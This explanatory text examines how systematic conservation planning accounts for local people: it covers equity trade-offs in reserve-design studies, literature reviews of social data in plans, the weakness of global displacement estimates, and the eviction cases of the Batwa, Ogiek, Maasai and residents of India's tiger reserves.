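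The version with only the five common methods did better than Kockel and colleagues expected. Almost all of the 863 grounds kept at least 75% of their area, so the heavy loss of one community's pot-trap sites was an exception. Leaving a group out probably does little harm when its members use the same places as people in the model, and much more when they depend on a place that nobody else uses. A planner can't tell which case applies without finding out where the missing group goes.

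Existing records lacked that information. The region had no maps of fishing, and local counts of fishers differed in whether they included women, people using less common methods, and unregistered fishers, many of whom don't register because of the fee. Kockel and colleagues estimated from what workshop participants told them that the area had about 9,000 small-scale fishers, roughly 2,400 of them women. Most of the women gathered shellfish and other food by hand between the tides, close to shore, where governments tend to put reserves because reserves there are easier to police.

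The plan built from the full list avoided the worst losses with only a small increase in reserve area. On average, it needed 7.6% more area than the plan built from municipal data and 4.7% more than the plan with only the common methods.

Equal shares of area are still a rough measure of equal harm. Participants marked every site their community had used in the past year, however rarely, so a reef that families visited daily counted the same as one they visited once. The measure also did not account for whether a fisher had a boat to reach another fishing ground or knew another way to fish.

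### How much a fairer plan costs

Conservation budgets are small, so planners may worry that spending on fairness will leave species unprotected. *Achieving the triple bottom line* (Halpern, Klein and colleagues, 2013) measured the trade-off between equity and conservation for marine reserves in California, the Raja Ampat islands of Indonesia, and the Coral Triangle, the wider region of Southeast Asia that includes Raja Ampat.

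The researchers explain their method in The Conversation's *Equity, economy or environment*. They compared losses among fishing industries in California, villages in Raja Ampat and countries in the Coral Triangle, using the Gini coefficient, a measure that economists usually apply to income. For n groups with losses x<sub>i</sub> and an average loss of x̄, it is:

G = Σ<sub>i</sub>Σ<sub>j</sub> |x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>| / (2n²x̄)

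If four villages each lose 10% of their fishing grounds, G is 0. If one village loses 40% and the others lose nothing, the average loss is still 10%, but G is 0.75.

Halpern and colleagues found that planners could often increase equity up to a point with little effect on conservation, but further increases reduced conservation much more. The result depended on how they defined equity. Under some definitions conservation fell steadily as equity rose, and under others there was no trade-off.

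In Southeast Misool, the study area in Raja Ampat, some important types of coral reef occur only in a few villages' traditional fishing grounds. Protecting every type means closing more of those villages' waters, so conservation can conflict with treating villages equally. The most equal plan failed to protect every type. Better cost data would not remove this conflict, because those reef types can't be protected anywhere else. A larger budget did allow plans that were both fairer and better for conservation.

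The Gini coefficient is a weak safeguard on its own because it measures only how evenly a plan spreads losses. It would also be 0 if all four villages lost 90% of their grounds. A planner who wants nobody to lose too much needs a separate limit, such as the 75% minimum in Sogod Bay. Equal losses may not seem fair to the people concerned, either. The researchers ask why a plan should treat someone who has fished a place for 40 years the same as a newcomer who fishes there once a month for fun.

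Efficiency and equity also have to be balanced between countries. *Balancing efficiency and equity in regional and national pathways* (2026) used Marxan to compare regional and national plans for 29 Caribbean jurisdictions and found trade-offs among cost, equity and conservation. A regional plan can save money by putting reserves wherever they are cheapest, but some countries may then give up more of their waters than others.

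How a planner enters people's losses can make the trade-off better or worse. In *Efficient and equitable design of marine protected areas in Fiji*, Gurney, Pressey and colleagues (2015) planned reserves closed to fishing in Kubulau. They entered fishers' losses either as a cost or as objectives, and treated fishers either as one group or as several. They compared how well each plan met its biodiversity and fisheries objectives, and how evenly it spread lost catch among groups of fishers.

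As the biodiversity objectives rose, outcomes for fisheries and equity worsened little at first and more later. The trade-off was mildest when each group of fishers had its own objective. Gurney and colleagues add that the methods they compared need similar data and expertise, so a planner who has already mapped each group's fishing gains little by combining everyone into a single cost.

Sparing smallholders in Mbaracayú raised the total cost by 90%, which seems to be the best support for the worry about cost, but the program left everyone else's losses out of its objective. A planner could instead minimize the total cost while limiting smallholders' losses to $0.3 million. The $5.7 million plan already meets that limit, so 90% is the most that this protection could add on that map, and the best plan might cost a good deal less. In Sogod Bay, a carefully chosen limit added only 7.6%. Neither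 figure applies generally, because the cost of fairness depends on where people and species live.

### Plans that people can refuse

The losses in all these experiments are estimates from models. No government closed a reef or moved a family because of the experiments, so nobody had to decide whether to obey. For Kubulau, the Wildlife Conservation Society estimated fishers' losses from how many food fish lived on each reef and how likely each type of gear was to catch them. By this estimate, closing the fringing reef between the villages of Navatu and Kiobo would cause fishers the largest losses. The calculation may be a good guide to lost catch, but an elderly fisher who can reach only the nearest reef could lose much more than its fish are worth.

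Whether a plan helps species also depends on how people respond to it. Klein, McKinnon and colleagues (2015), in *Social equity and the probability of success of biodiversity conservation*, proposed judging a plan by its conservation benefit multiplied by its chance of success, with equity influencing both. Suppose an equity score, E, runs from 0 to 1. Let the chance of success equal E, and let the benefit of a successful plan be 1 − E²/2, so that fairer plans protect somewhat less. The expected benefit is then E − E³/2, which peaks at 0.54 when E is about 0.82. With these invented numbers, neglecting equity reduces the expected benefit far more than perfect equity does. It falls to 0.37 when E is 0.4, but only to 0.50 when E is 1.

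The answer depends on the curve assumed to relate fairness to success. Klein and colleagues hypothesize that success might level off once the most vocal groups support a plan, or even fall if powerful groups resent sharing, but they say these patterns still need testing. They also acknowledge that some conservation projects have met their goals while displacing local people. This practical case for fairness, like the one in Marxan's manual, therefore gives planners little reason to treat a community fairly if it cannot obstruct a plan.

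Adams, Pressey and Stoeckl (2014), in *Estimating Landholders’ Probability of Participating in a Stewardship Program*, tried to measure in advance how landholders would respond. They studied the Daly River catchment, about 5.2 million hectares in Australia's Northern Territory, where the government was considering paying landholders to manage part of their property for conservation. They sent a survey to 440 pastoral landholders, and 92 replied. Respondents chose repeatedly among a permanent conservation covenant, a less binding management agreement, and selling the property, while the payments and the amount of land varied.

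Adams and colleagues used the answers to estimate each landholder's probability of joining. The average rose from 42% when the government paid half the cost of conservation work to 64% when it paid the full cost under an agreement and one and a half times the cost under a covenant. Owners of large properties were less willing to join. In the model, the owner of a property ten times larger has about a quarter of the odds of choosing a covenant over a sale.

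Large properties were also the cheapest to manage per hectare, so minimizing cost conflicted with choosing willing landholders. The researchers gave the planning software an annual budget of $1.5 million and 110 conservation objectives. When the plan was based on costs but not willingness, it met 101 objectives, but the selected landholders had an average probability of joining of 12.6%. Adding a target for willingness raised that to 20.2% and shifted the plan towards smaller properties. The plan then met 99 objectives and covered 620,000 hectares instead of 740,000.

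Losing two objectives on paper seems worthwhile if more landholders might accept the plan. But the average probability across all properties was 32.7%, so even the improved plan favoured landholders who were less willing than average.

These probabilities do not measure free consent, because the survey had no option to keep the land and decline the program. Adams and colleagues modeled the survey on a Queensland policy that required people leasing land of conservation value to accept an agreement or let the state acquire their property. A landholder who chooses a covenant over losing the farm is expressing a preference under considerable pressure. The researchers expected fewer landholders to join if they could refuse, and called their own estimates optimistic.

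The model could add new Indigenous Protected Areas at a flat cost of $2.25 per hectare. Traditional owners and the Australian government establish these areas by agreement, but the estimates of willingness covered only cattle ranchers' pastoral properties. The plan therefore included no estimate of whether traditional owners would agree.

### Comparing the program's choices with the community's

Researchers can also ask local people where they would put reserves before showing them a program's answer. For *Comparing and integrating community-based and science-based approaches to prioritizing marine areas*, Ban, Picard and Vincent (2009) interviewed knowledgeable resource users in two regions of British Columbia, alone and in groups, about which marine areas deserved protection. Separately, they used Marxan to select areas from data on species and the physical environment.

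The two maps were very similar close to shore, and Ban and colleagues report that the resource users considered the software's maps fairly good at identifying important places. Ban (2008) reports in *Multiple perspectives for envisioning marine protected areas* that participants preferred a combination of the two approaches, and that this combination also met every conservation objective.

When Ban and colleagues entered commercial fishing and human impacts on the sea as costs, Marxan's plans no longer matched the community's map or Marxan's own earlier one. The earlier match was about which places were valuable for nature, which is easier to agree on than whose fishing should be restricted. The comparison measured overlap between maps and did not estimate how each plan would divide losses among fishers.

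Community choices also worked reasonably well in the central Philippines, where local people had set up 30 marine reserves with little use of biological data. The law required protection to expand to 15% of marine waters. In *Systematic marine conservation planning in data-poor regions*, Ban, Hansen and colleagues (2009) used Marxan to test whether the existing reserves would hinder that expansion. They found that the reserves did not limit the options for a larger network and seemed to have built the public support it would need.

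Such reserves can still miss species that a systematic search would include. *Hindsight in marine protected area selection* compared existing reserves with Marxan's selections and found that the existing ones protected more ecological features than chance would predict, but fewer than systematic planning could have. It also found that collecting and analysing the necessary data would have been expensive for conservation planners in developing countries. A planner with little money might therefore start with the places that residents already want to protect, and use Marxan to look for what those places lack. Each addition would need its own discussion with the people who use it, because they may support the first reserves but not the next.

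## Reviews of how planners include people

The experiments in Mbaracayú, Sogod Bay and Kubulau came from researchers who set out to study how conservation affects people. They show that planners can account for local people, but not how often planners do so. Several reviews estimate how often by counting published studies, and their results depend heavily on what the reviewers counted.

### What the 6% figure measures

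A 2024 review of 2,456 case studies counted social information only if it referred to places on a map, came from a participatory method such as interviews or workshops, and went into the spatial model. Just 146 case studies, or 6%, met all three conditions. Araújo (2025), in *Conflicting rationalities limit the uptake of spatial conservation prioritizations*, cites this review and writes that only 6% of the case studies considered social dimensions, but some of the other 94% may have considered people in ways the review did not count.

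A plan that priced farmland from government records would fail the second condition. A plan would fail the third if its planners spent a year talking to villagers but never entered what they learned into the model. The 94% therefore includes both plans that left people out and plans that accounted for them only through prices based on official data. The reviewers write that planners seldom go beyond "demographic and economic surrogates", so pricing may have been fairly common, but they did not count how many plans used it.

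The total of 2,456 may also include case studies that did not involve choosing places to protect, because the reviewers' search brought in research on habitat suitability and species distributions.

Of the 146 studies, 98 included people's preferences and priorities, 35 their values, 25 local knowledge and 8 perceptions, with some studies in more than one category. Tenure and consent are not among these categories, so the 6% is not the share of plans that protect people.

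More than half of the 146 studies date from 2015 or later. This is weak evidence that habits changed, because the whole field grew quickly. Of the documents in the review's wider collection, 84% appeared after 2010.

### More costs and fewer targets in marine plans

Baker-Médard, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Socialscape Ecology*, examined a smaller group of studies in more detail. They found 778 studies that mentioned Marxan and marine conservation, and kept 89 from 2005 to 2020. Because they dropped studies with no social cost layer, we can't tell from their review how often planners leave people out. They also counted ports, sewage pollution and urban centres as social costs, although these are not losses to residents.

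The number of cost variables per study rose by 5% a year, while the number of social targets, such as an amount of small-scale fishing ground to secure, fell by about 11% a year. There were about a tenth as many targets as cost variables. Baker-Médard and colleagues had expected planners to include people in more ways over time, especially after Marxan with Zones made such targets easier to use in 2009. They suggest planners may have found the newer program's results hard to interpret.

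In these studies, pricing became more detailed while targets became rarer. But some of the targets covered dive sites, tourist facilities and research stations, so they would have done little for local people anyway. Locked-out units sometimes served businesses too. In one study, planners excluded places with marinas and rock walls built for industrial and commercial use.

Baker-Médard and colleagues also scored each study from 0 to 3 in six categories. The studies scored highest on the source of their social data, with more than half using data collected or checked locally. Between 25% and 35% took some account of marine property, meaning local rights or claims to the sea, and a similar share considered how a reserve might benefit people who use it. Fewer than 15% reported that stakeholders directly helped choose priority areas. Scores in the last three of these categories did not improve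 significantly over the period.

Only the category for change over time did, mostly because planners added climate change. They may have done so because they can download climate projections, whereas they have to ask residents who holds the fishing rights. Thirteen of the 89 studies took social data from ready-made indices of human impact, and few of those also involved local people.

Studies that scored well on participation usually scored well on other measures too, most clearly on marine property. Planners may learn about customary rights by talking to residents, although researchers who care about participation may also care about those rights. The number of variables in a study is a cruder measure. Baker-Médard and colleagues describe a study with only three social costs that represented residents unusually well, because it included religious sites and fishers had mapped their own subsistence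 grounds.

### Which kinds of fairness researchers study

Research on fairness in conservation has a similar imbalance. In *How just and just how?*, Friedman, Law and Bennett (2018) reviewed 138 empirical studies and recorded which dimensions of equity each one analysed with data and which it only discussed.

| Dimension | What it concerns | Analysed | Only discussed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Distribution | Who bears the costs and who gets the benefits | 67% | 22% |
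| Procedure | Who takes part in decisions, and how | 36% | 42% |
| Recognition | Respect for people's identities, histories, values and interests | 10% | 38% |
| Context | The social, economic and political circumstances | Under 10% | 47% |

Distribution is also the dimension that planning software handles best, since it can compare losses between groups. But studying distribution alone can be misleading. Friedman and colleagues cite work on Bukit Baka Bukit Raya National Park in Indonesia, where a study that measured only payments would have recorded a benefit, even though accepting compensation could make it seem legitimate to ignore people's traditional rights.

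Studies of procedure often looked at participation late in a project. Of the 107 that analysed or discussed procedure, 47 considered participation while conservation work was under way, 24 when people set the objectives, and 14 when the project began. Someone who joins only once work is under way may help to run a reserve without having had a say in whether it should exist.

Of the studies, 40% reported negative results for equity, 36% mixed results and 13% positive ones. Friedman and colleagues point out that researchers concentrated on countries with weaker governance, where they were more likely to find injustice, so these figures don't measure the rate of harm for conservation as a whole. Outsiders also did much of the research. In 59% of the studies from sub-Saharan Africa, every author worked at an institution outside the country studied.

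About 62% of the studies in the review gave a practical reason for considering equity, such as that fair projects conserve nature better. That may well be true, but 61% of all the studies measured no environmental variable, so much of this research could not have tested it. A planner who wants to justify protecting residents has a stronger argument in their rights than in a promised gain for wildlife.

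### How often plans lead to action

A plan can displace people only if someone carries it out, so it matters how many of these studies influenced a decision. *Knowing but not doing* (Knight, Cowling and colleagues, 2008) reviewed published conservation assessments, which identify priority areas, and surveyed the researchers responsible. Two-thirds of the assessments led to no conservation action, mainly because most researchers never planned for it.

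Later writers have changed the claim slightly. *Conservation, mismatch and the research–implementation gap* restates it as a finding that two-thirds of assessments "do not plan for action". The difference matters because a plan that a ministry rejects has failed in its purpose, unlike an exercise written to test an algorithm.

Evidence about results is even scarcer. McIntosh, Chapman and colleagues (2018), in *Absence of evidence for the conservation outcomes of systematic conservation planning*, searched 29 sources, including the websites of conservation organisations. They selected 1,209 articles for full reading and could obtain 973 in English. Only 69 dealt with a planning process that met their definition and scope. Of these, 23 reported no outcomes, 43 reported outcomes without a rigorous enough evaluation, and three evaluated outcomes rigorously enough to meet the review's standard.

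The review that Araújo cites mistakenly describes this result as 43 reports of outcomes from 1,200 planning projects. The 1,200 were articles, and McIntosh and colleagues rejected most of them because they were not about systematic conservation planning as the team defined it.

Even the three that passed were limited, and none measured what happened to species or habitats. The Nature Conservancy, a US conservation organisation, compared its land purchases with its own priority maps. The purchases tended to match the maps, but their pattern did not change after it introduced formal assessments. In Mexico's Gulf of California, researchers asked experts what seven planning exercises had achieved, but only one met the definition. On the island of Réunion, planners reflected on their own work.

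They would also have revealed little about displacement. McIntosh and colleagues listed the outcomes they were looking for, and the list had no entry for lost homes or lost access to land. The social outcomes included trust, collaboration and stakeholders' attitudes. The definition of a financial outcome was broad enough to cover a household's lost property, but all its examples concerned conservation spending.

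McIntosh and colleagues stress that a lack of evaluations is not evidence that planning fails. Plans may also be used more often than published papers suggest. Sinclair, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2018) surveyed practitioners online for *The use, and usefulness, of spatial conservation prioritizations*. According to McIntosh and colleagues, the respondents reported far more implementation than appears in the published literature. People whose plans succeeded may have been more willing to respond, but an agency that has just created a reserve also has little reason to write a journal article about it.

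It is hard to say whether the plans that governments use treat people better or worse than the average published study. In the marine review, the studies that scored highest were often meant to be carried out. But Baker-Médard and colleagues also cite a review of European waters that found social factors missing or underrepresented in plans meant to be carried out.

### Whether the planning steps should change

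Araújo thinks planners' neglect of social and political matters is a key reason governments make little use of their work. Araújo distinguishes four kinds of reasoning. Suppose a village uses a forest that contains a rare frog. Technical reasoning is about finding a plan that meets the target for the frog, and economic reasoning is about finding the cheapest one. Social reasoning is about what the villagers need and whether they support the plan, and they may disagree among themselves. Political reasoning is about whose support the government needs, perhaps that of a landowner across the valley.

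Each kind of reasoning can lead to a different map. Conventional planning deals with the first two, and Araújo warns that politicians may see its results as scientists taking over their decisions. The proposed remedy changes each of the six steps in the 2000 scheme.

| Original step | Araújo's version |
|---|---|
| Compile data on biodiversity | Compile data on stakeholders' interests as well |
| Identify conservation goals | Define goals and constraints together with stakeholders |
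| Review existing conservation areas | Review their social impacts as well |
| Select additional areas | Explore new areas in a design shared with stakeholders |
| Implement conservation actions | Implement them flexibly and adapt them |
| Maintain the areas' values | Maintain them with continuous stakeholder engagement |

Araújo also wants planners to offer several scenarios instead of one. Government agencies would broker a deal between the parties, and disputes would go to formal mediation.

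The second and third changes would help local people most. Residents could help define a constraint that becomes a limit in the model, and a review of existing reserves could uncover old losses before a new plan adds to them. Araújo counts local communities among the actors whose support matters, but none of the six revised steps requires their consent. Political reasoning could even make things worse for a weak community, because a compromise that wins over the powerful may put the reserve on land whose users have no influence.

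Planners can fairly reply that much of this is already in their textbooks. *Engage the hodgepodge* had urged them to include economic, human and social factors 14 years earlier, in 2011. Araújo's comparison also starts from the six-step scheme instead of the later eleven-stage one. In the later scheme, stakeholders join at the second stage and, in the version that McIntosh and colleagues reproduce, stay involved throughout. By this account, a review of only the inputs to Marxan will miss most of the points where people could have shaped the plan. Baker-Médard and colleagues accept that their review has this limit.

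Grantham, Adams and colleagues, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature's spatial planning taskforce, go further in a 2026 preprint, *Achieving Target 1 through effective spatial planning underpins the long-term success*. They write that planning should include free, prior and informed consent "at all stages" and involve the full range of stakeholders from the beginning. They argue that the necessary tools already exist, but that a lack of familiarity, institutional trust and capacity limits their use. They point to South Africa, where conservation maps feed into municipal and provincial plans that have legal weight.

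This defence is right about the frameworks, but it is weak evidence of how often planners follow them. McIntosh and colleagues set aside 186 articles that resembled systematic conservation planning but didn't meet their definition. Most contained only the software stage, usually as a hypothetical exercise or a test of a new method, so they had no stage at which residents could have objected. McIntosh and colleagues suspect that even working planners pick the stages that suit their budget and skills, so an eleven-stage framework is poor evidence that anyone consulted a particular village.

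The software stage can also disrupt other stages of planning. On Réunion, planners had to abandon part of their consultation because participants rejected Marxan. The participants objected to assumptions built into the tool, such as giving biodiversity a value, so more meetings would not have resolved their objection.

### Plans and conversations outside the literature

All these reviews depend on what people chose to publish. The global review and the marine review both left out reports by governments and conservation organisations, and covered only case studies in English. Baker-Médard and colleagues think they may have underestimated how carefully planners consider people, since organisations that carry out plans often write reports instead of papers. They could also have overestimated it, since some unpublished government plans may have involved no negotiation.

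Published papers can be vague about how people took part. In 28 of the 146 participatory studies in the global review, the researchers did not explain how they had collected the social data. Some wrote only that stakeholders were "brought together", which could mean anything from a single afternoon to a month of workshops.

The reviews' literature searches also predate the 30×30 target. The latest search took place in July 2021, and countries adopted the target in December 2022, so the counts can't show how planners have treated people since then.

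Papers may omit some of the most important decisions. If a community refuses a reserve at an early meeting and the planner drops its land before running the program, the published map will show a reserve somewhere else. If the planner ignores the refusal, the paper may not mention that either. A researcher would need the minutes of the meeting or the residents' account to tell what happened.

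## The record of displacement from protected areas

Most evidence about removals from protected areas comes from eviction reports, court files and the accounts of people who lost their land. This evidence shows in detail how governments cleared particular places. It is a much weaker basis for estimating how often removals have happened, although researchers and campaigners regularly quote world totals.

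### From 250,000 people to 173 million

*Eviction for Conservation* (Brockington and Igoe, 2006), the most thorough survey of people moved out of protected areas, does not give a total number of people displaced. Brockington and Igoe collected every English-language report they could find, 246 works covering 184 places, when the world had more than 100,000 protected areas. Of the 220 works about particular places, 105 mentioned only that a removal had happened, and 55 examined in detail how people's livelihoods had changed. Few gave the number of people moved, and those figures ranged from five families to tens of thousands of people.

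The survey also shows that removals are hard to date. Of the 246 works, 213 appeared in 1990 or later, but most of the protected areas they covered were established before 1980. Many of the authors were historians documenting old evictions. In other places, governments founded a park and began enforcing the law against living in it only decades later, so we can't tell from a park's founding date when people had to leave.

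According to a widely quoted figure, governments evicted more than 250,000 people from protected areas in 15 countries between 1990 and 2014. *Cornered by PAs* (Tauli-Corpuz, Alcorn and colleagues, 2020) attributes the figure to Kashwan, a political scientist. A news report excerpted by the Rights and Resources Initiative, an advocacy group in Washington, attributes it to the Initiative itself. *Rights not 'fortress conservation' key to save planet, says UN expert* attributes it to the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples. These are probably not three independent counts, because Tauli-Corpuz was the Rapporteur and wrote the 2020 paper with people from the Initiative. Kashwan's *Inequality, democracy, and the environment* (2017) compared 137 countries to explain why some designate more protected land than others, not to count evicted people.

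Whatever its origin, the supposed total of 250,000 people displaced in 15 countries over 24 years must be narrow in scope. Kashwan (2019) writes that India's forestry agencies displaced 150,000 peasant families in 2002 and 2003 when they cleared farmland inside state forests. At five people per family, that is 750,000 people, three times the supposed total. The total must therefore leave out either India or forests that are not formally protected areas. It makes sense as a minimum for reported evictions, but not as an estimate of everyone conservation has displaced.

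The far larger range, from 10.8 million to 173 million people worldwide, is usually attributed to Charles Geisler, a sociologist at Cornell University. In an earlier paper on Africa, *From Refuge to Refugee*, Geisler and de Sousa (2000) assumed that the continent's protected land had once been sparsely settled, with between 1 and 16 people per square kilometre. They multiplied those densities by the land's area, about 1.54 million square kilometres, to get 1.5 million to 24.5 million displaced people. The worldwide range probably comes from the same calculation on about 10.8 million square kilometres, because its upper end is also 16 times its lower end.

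This calculation assumes that people lived throughout the protected land and that all of them left, instead of counting those who moved. But Brockington and Igoe cite a study of 91 tropical protected areas that found people living in 70% of them. The estimate also grows whenever a government designates more land as protected. Geisler and de Sousa's own figures show the world's protected area doubling between 1985 and 1997, which would double the estimate even if nobody had moved.

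Geisler and de Sousa tried two other methods, with very different results.

| Method | Area covered | People |
|---|---|---:|
| Adding up case reports | Selected African parks | About 435,000 |
| 1 to 16 people per km², strictest protected areas | Africa | 0.9–14.4 million |
| 1 to 16 people per km², wider set of protected areas | Africa | 1.5–24.5 million |
| Half of Kenya's density, strictest protected areas | Africa | 22.9 million |
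| Half of Kenya's density, wider set of protected areas | Africa | 39.5 million |

The last two rows start from an estimate that 2.1 million people could be living on Kenya's conservation land. Geisler and de Sousa acknowledge that this approach suggests how many people protected land might support if governments reopened it, not how many people governments removed. The first row is a sum of the cases in their table, and more than half of it comes from one entry, 250,000 people for South Africa's Kruger National Park. The sum leaves out 100,000 people whom the table assigns to Royal Chitwan National Park in Malawi, because Chitwan is in Nepal.

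Estimates like these tend to lose their caveats as writers repeat them. Fanari (2019) writes that conservation has displaced 10 to 20 million people, citing Agrawal and Redford, who offered the figure as speculation. *Conservation, Human Rights, and Poverty Reduction* (Brockington et al., 2006) cites Kothari's figure of nearly 4 million people in India who faced eviction after a change in policy. A reader could easily mistake this for a count of people already evicted.

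Even a perfect count of evictions would leave out economic displacement. In *Eviction for Conservation*, the short version of their survey in Current Conservation, Brockington and Igoe warn that eviction is not the most common problem people face around protected areas, and that focusing on it could distract from the others. About 396 million people already live inside protected areas, according to Wyss Academy's *Billions in the balance*, so economic displacement could affect far more people than eviction does.

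### The Batwa of Kahuzi-Biega

The Batwa, who hunted and gathered, lived in the highland forest near Bukavu, in the east of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 1970 the government made about 600 square kilometres of this forest into Kahuzi-Biega National Park to protect the eastern lowland gorilla. In 1975 it extended the park to about 6,000 square kilometres. The law prohibited living in national parks, and during the 1970s officials and soldiers forced the Batwa out. Accounts of the number expelled range from about 3,000 to 6,000.

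The state paid them nothing and gave them no other land. Many settled on the edge of the park as squatters or worked on other people's farms. Such displacement was common in the region. Tauli-Corpuz and colleagues cite a Rainforest Foundation UK study of 34 protected areas in the Congo Basin, which found that creating 26 of them had wholly or partly displaced local communities. The study found no evidence that anyone had compensated these communities.

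The Batwa had gone years without a remedy in the Congolese courts when Minority Rights Group and a local organisation took their case to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights in 2015. The Commission decided in 2022 that the state had violated the Batwa's rights to property, culture and natural resources, among others, and published the decision in 2024. It called on the government to return the land under collective title, pay compensation and apologise. These remedies fit Lomax and colleagues' account of international law, under which Indigenous peoples have a right to own the lands they have traditionally occupied and to recover those they have lost. But the Commission's decisions are recommendations, and it cannot force a government to carry them out.

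Several hundred Batwa had already stopped waiting and moved back into the park in October 2018. Guards and soldiers attacked their settlements in 2019 and again in 2021, and an investigation for Minority Rights Group reported at least 20 deaths. After the Batwa returned, loggers and charcoal makers cleared parts of the highland forest, sometimes by agreement with Batwa leaders.

This clearing shows that a return does not automatically protect trees, and defenders of the removal can cite it as evidence that people and gorillas can't share the forest. But these families came back after four decades without land, to a region where armed groups profit from timber and charcoal. Their choices in those conditions are poor evidence of how the Batwa used the forest before 1970, or how they would use it with secure title and an income.

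### The Ogiek of the Mau Forest

The case of the Ogiek, traditionally hunters and beekeepers, went to a stronger legal forum, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, and depended partly on whether the government's conservation argument was true. In October 2009 the Kenya Forest Service gave the Ogiek and other residents of the Mau Forest 30 days to leave. The African Commission, which brought the case, put the number of Ogiek at about 20,000, of whom some 15,000 lived in the greater Mau. The Ogiek held the land by custom. The government argued that it was state land and a reserved water catchment, and that conservation required everyone to leave.

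Rivers that rise in the Mau supply farms, towns and lakes across western Kenya. The Court accepted that a government may restrict property rights in the public interest if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. But in its 2017 judgment it found that Kenya had produced no evidence that the Ogiek were the main cause of the forest's decline. Official reports attributed the decline to settlement by other groups, the government's own decisions to release forest land, and badly planned logging concessions. The Court found that Kenya had violated seven articles of the African Charter, including those on property, religion, culture and development.

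In its June 2022 judgment on reparations, the Court ordered Kenya to pay 57.85 million shillings for material losses and 100 million for moral harm into a fund for the community. Divided among 20,000 people, that is about 7,900 shillings each, or less than $70 at the exchange rate of the time. The Commission had asked for nearly $300 million for material losses alone, but the Court did not accept its calculation and set a sum at its own discretion. The Court also ordered Kenya to mark out the Ogiek's ancestral land, in consultation with them, and grant them collective title, which was worth far more to them than the money.

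In November 2023 officials evicted about 700 Ogiek from Sasimwani, in the same forest. Mbenywe reports in *Nine years after historic court win, Ogiek are still fighting* that they were still trying to stay in their homes nine years after the first judgment. The case forced the government to defend its factual claims before judges, which no optimization or consultation had done. The ruling did not give the Ogiek control of the forest, because the government that lost the case had to carry out the order.

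### The Maasai of Ngorongoro

In 1959 Tanganyika's colonial government barred Maasai herders from Serengeti National Park and in return let them live and graze their animals in the new Ngorongoro Conservation Area next to it. Later governments added restrictions. They moved the Maasai off the floor of Ngorongoro crater in 1974 and banned farming in 1975. They relaxed the farming ban in 1992 but reimposed it in 2009.

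Since 2022 the government has been moving families to Msomera, roughly 600 kilometres away. It offers them a house, a few acres of farmland and cash. Human Rights Watch reported in 2024 that the government planned to relocate more than 82,000 people. That August the government removed the area's villages from the official register, thousands of Maasai protested, and a court suspended the order. President Samia Suluhu Hassan then agreed to set up two commissions, one on the land dispute and one on the relocations.

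Both commissions endorsed relocation in their 2026 reports, according to CIVICUS Lens' *The government should recognise the Maasai as conservationists rather than a threat* (2026). The government describes the moves as voluntary and necessary to stop environmental damage. Yannick Ndoinyo, the area's member of parliament, disagrees. Mwananchi's *Ndoinyo ataja kitakachomaliza changamoto Ngorongoro* (2026) quotes him as saying that many residents support conservation but do not want to leave their ancestral land.

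Some families probably chose Msomera, since a house and farmland would appeal to people who aren't allowed to farm at home. But Human Rights Watch also found that the government had cut money for schools and clinics inside the conservation area, and a family that leaves because the clinic has closed hasn't consented freely. Witness Radio's *Tanzania’s surge in conservation investments is under the UN spotlight* (2026) reports that the United Nations Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination has called on Tanzania to stop the evictions. The Standard's *Tanzania must stop forced evictions of Maasai* adds that, according to the committee, Maasai who opposed relocation had repeatedly faced arbitrary arrest and intimidation.

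The government's main scientific argument is that too many people and animals now live in the area. The population has grown from about 8,000 in 1959 to about 93,000 in a 2017 census, and officials have since put it above 100,000. The conservation area covers about 8,300 square kilometres, so 100,000 residents would mean about 12 people per square kilometre, which is still within the range that Geisler and de Sousa call sparse settlement. But density is a poor measure here, because much of the land is dry and the pressure on it comes mostly from livestock.

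Researchers who tracked the herds from the 1960s into the 1990s found that cattle numbers rose and fell with drought and disease but did not grow in step with the human population, so the average family had fewer and fewer animals. This supports the claim that herding alone can no longer feed everyone in Ngorongoro, but it is evidence against the claim that ever-growing herds were stripping the pasture, at least in those decades. The government can cite more recent official counts, which show many more sheep and goats.

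The wildlife evidence is mixed as well. In the decades after the Maasai left the crater floor, wildebeest there declined and buffalo increased. Ecologists attributed part of this to the taller, coarser grass that grew once grazing and burning stopped. The crater is a small and unusual part of the area, but its history is a reason not to assume that wildlife will recover wherever people leave.

Conflict over water can also look like overcrowding. In September 2026 allAfrica's *Tanzania* (2026) reported that two Maasai were killed in a dispute with Datoga herders over places with water inside the conservation area. The area may have too many animals for its water, or herders may be competing for what remains after the government closed other places to them, including three craters since 2016. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare pasture and water use in open and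 closed areas over several years, allowing for rainfall, rather than only count residents.

### India's tiger reserves and the "inviolate" area

India's relocations of people from tiger reserves depend on a number from population modeling. In 2005 investigators confirmed that poachers had killed every tiger in the Sariska reserve in Rajasthan, and the next year Parliament amended the country's wildlife law. The amendment requires the authorities to keep a core area of each tiger reserve, or "critical tiger habitat", "inviolate". Under the same clause, this must not affect the rights of Scheduled Tribes and other forest dwellers.

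The National Tiger Conservation Authority, which oversees the reserves, uses simulations to explain how large a core should be. A population of 80 to 100 tigers, with at least 20 breeding females, should be able to sustain itself, and the Authority estimates that it needs roughly 800 to 1,200 square kilometres. Breeding tigresses keep largely separate territories, so the area is roughly the number of tigresses multiplied by the size of a territory. If each needs 40 to 60 square kilometres, 20 of them need 800 to 1,200.

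Territory size depends heavily on prey. A tigress in the rich grasslands of Nepal's Chitwan may need only about 20 square kilometres, and at that density 20 tigresses would fit into 400 square kilometres. In a simulation Ullas Karanth and Bradley Stith published in 1999, the loss of prey greatly increased a tiger population's risk of dying out. More deer, as well as more land, could therefore make a reserve safer for tigers, and a single area figure for the whole country can only be a rough guide.

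More importantly, this calculation estimates how much good habitat a given number of tigers needs, but has no term for villagers. To conclude that nobody may live there, officials must also show that the residents kill more prey or tigers than the tiger population can withstand. That may be true of a large village with thousands of cattle but not of a hamlet whose residents collect honey.

The 2006 law requires this missing step. Before relocating anyone, officials must finish recognising the residents' forest rights. They must also establish that people's presence would cause irreversible damage and threaten the tigers' survival, and conclude that no reasonable form of coexistence is available. The village assembly and the people affected must give informed consent, and the new site must be ready before anyone loses existing rights. On paper, people stay unless every condition is met, which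 is close to treating them as protected.

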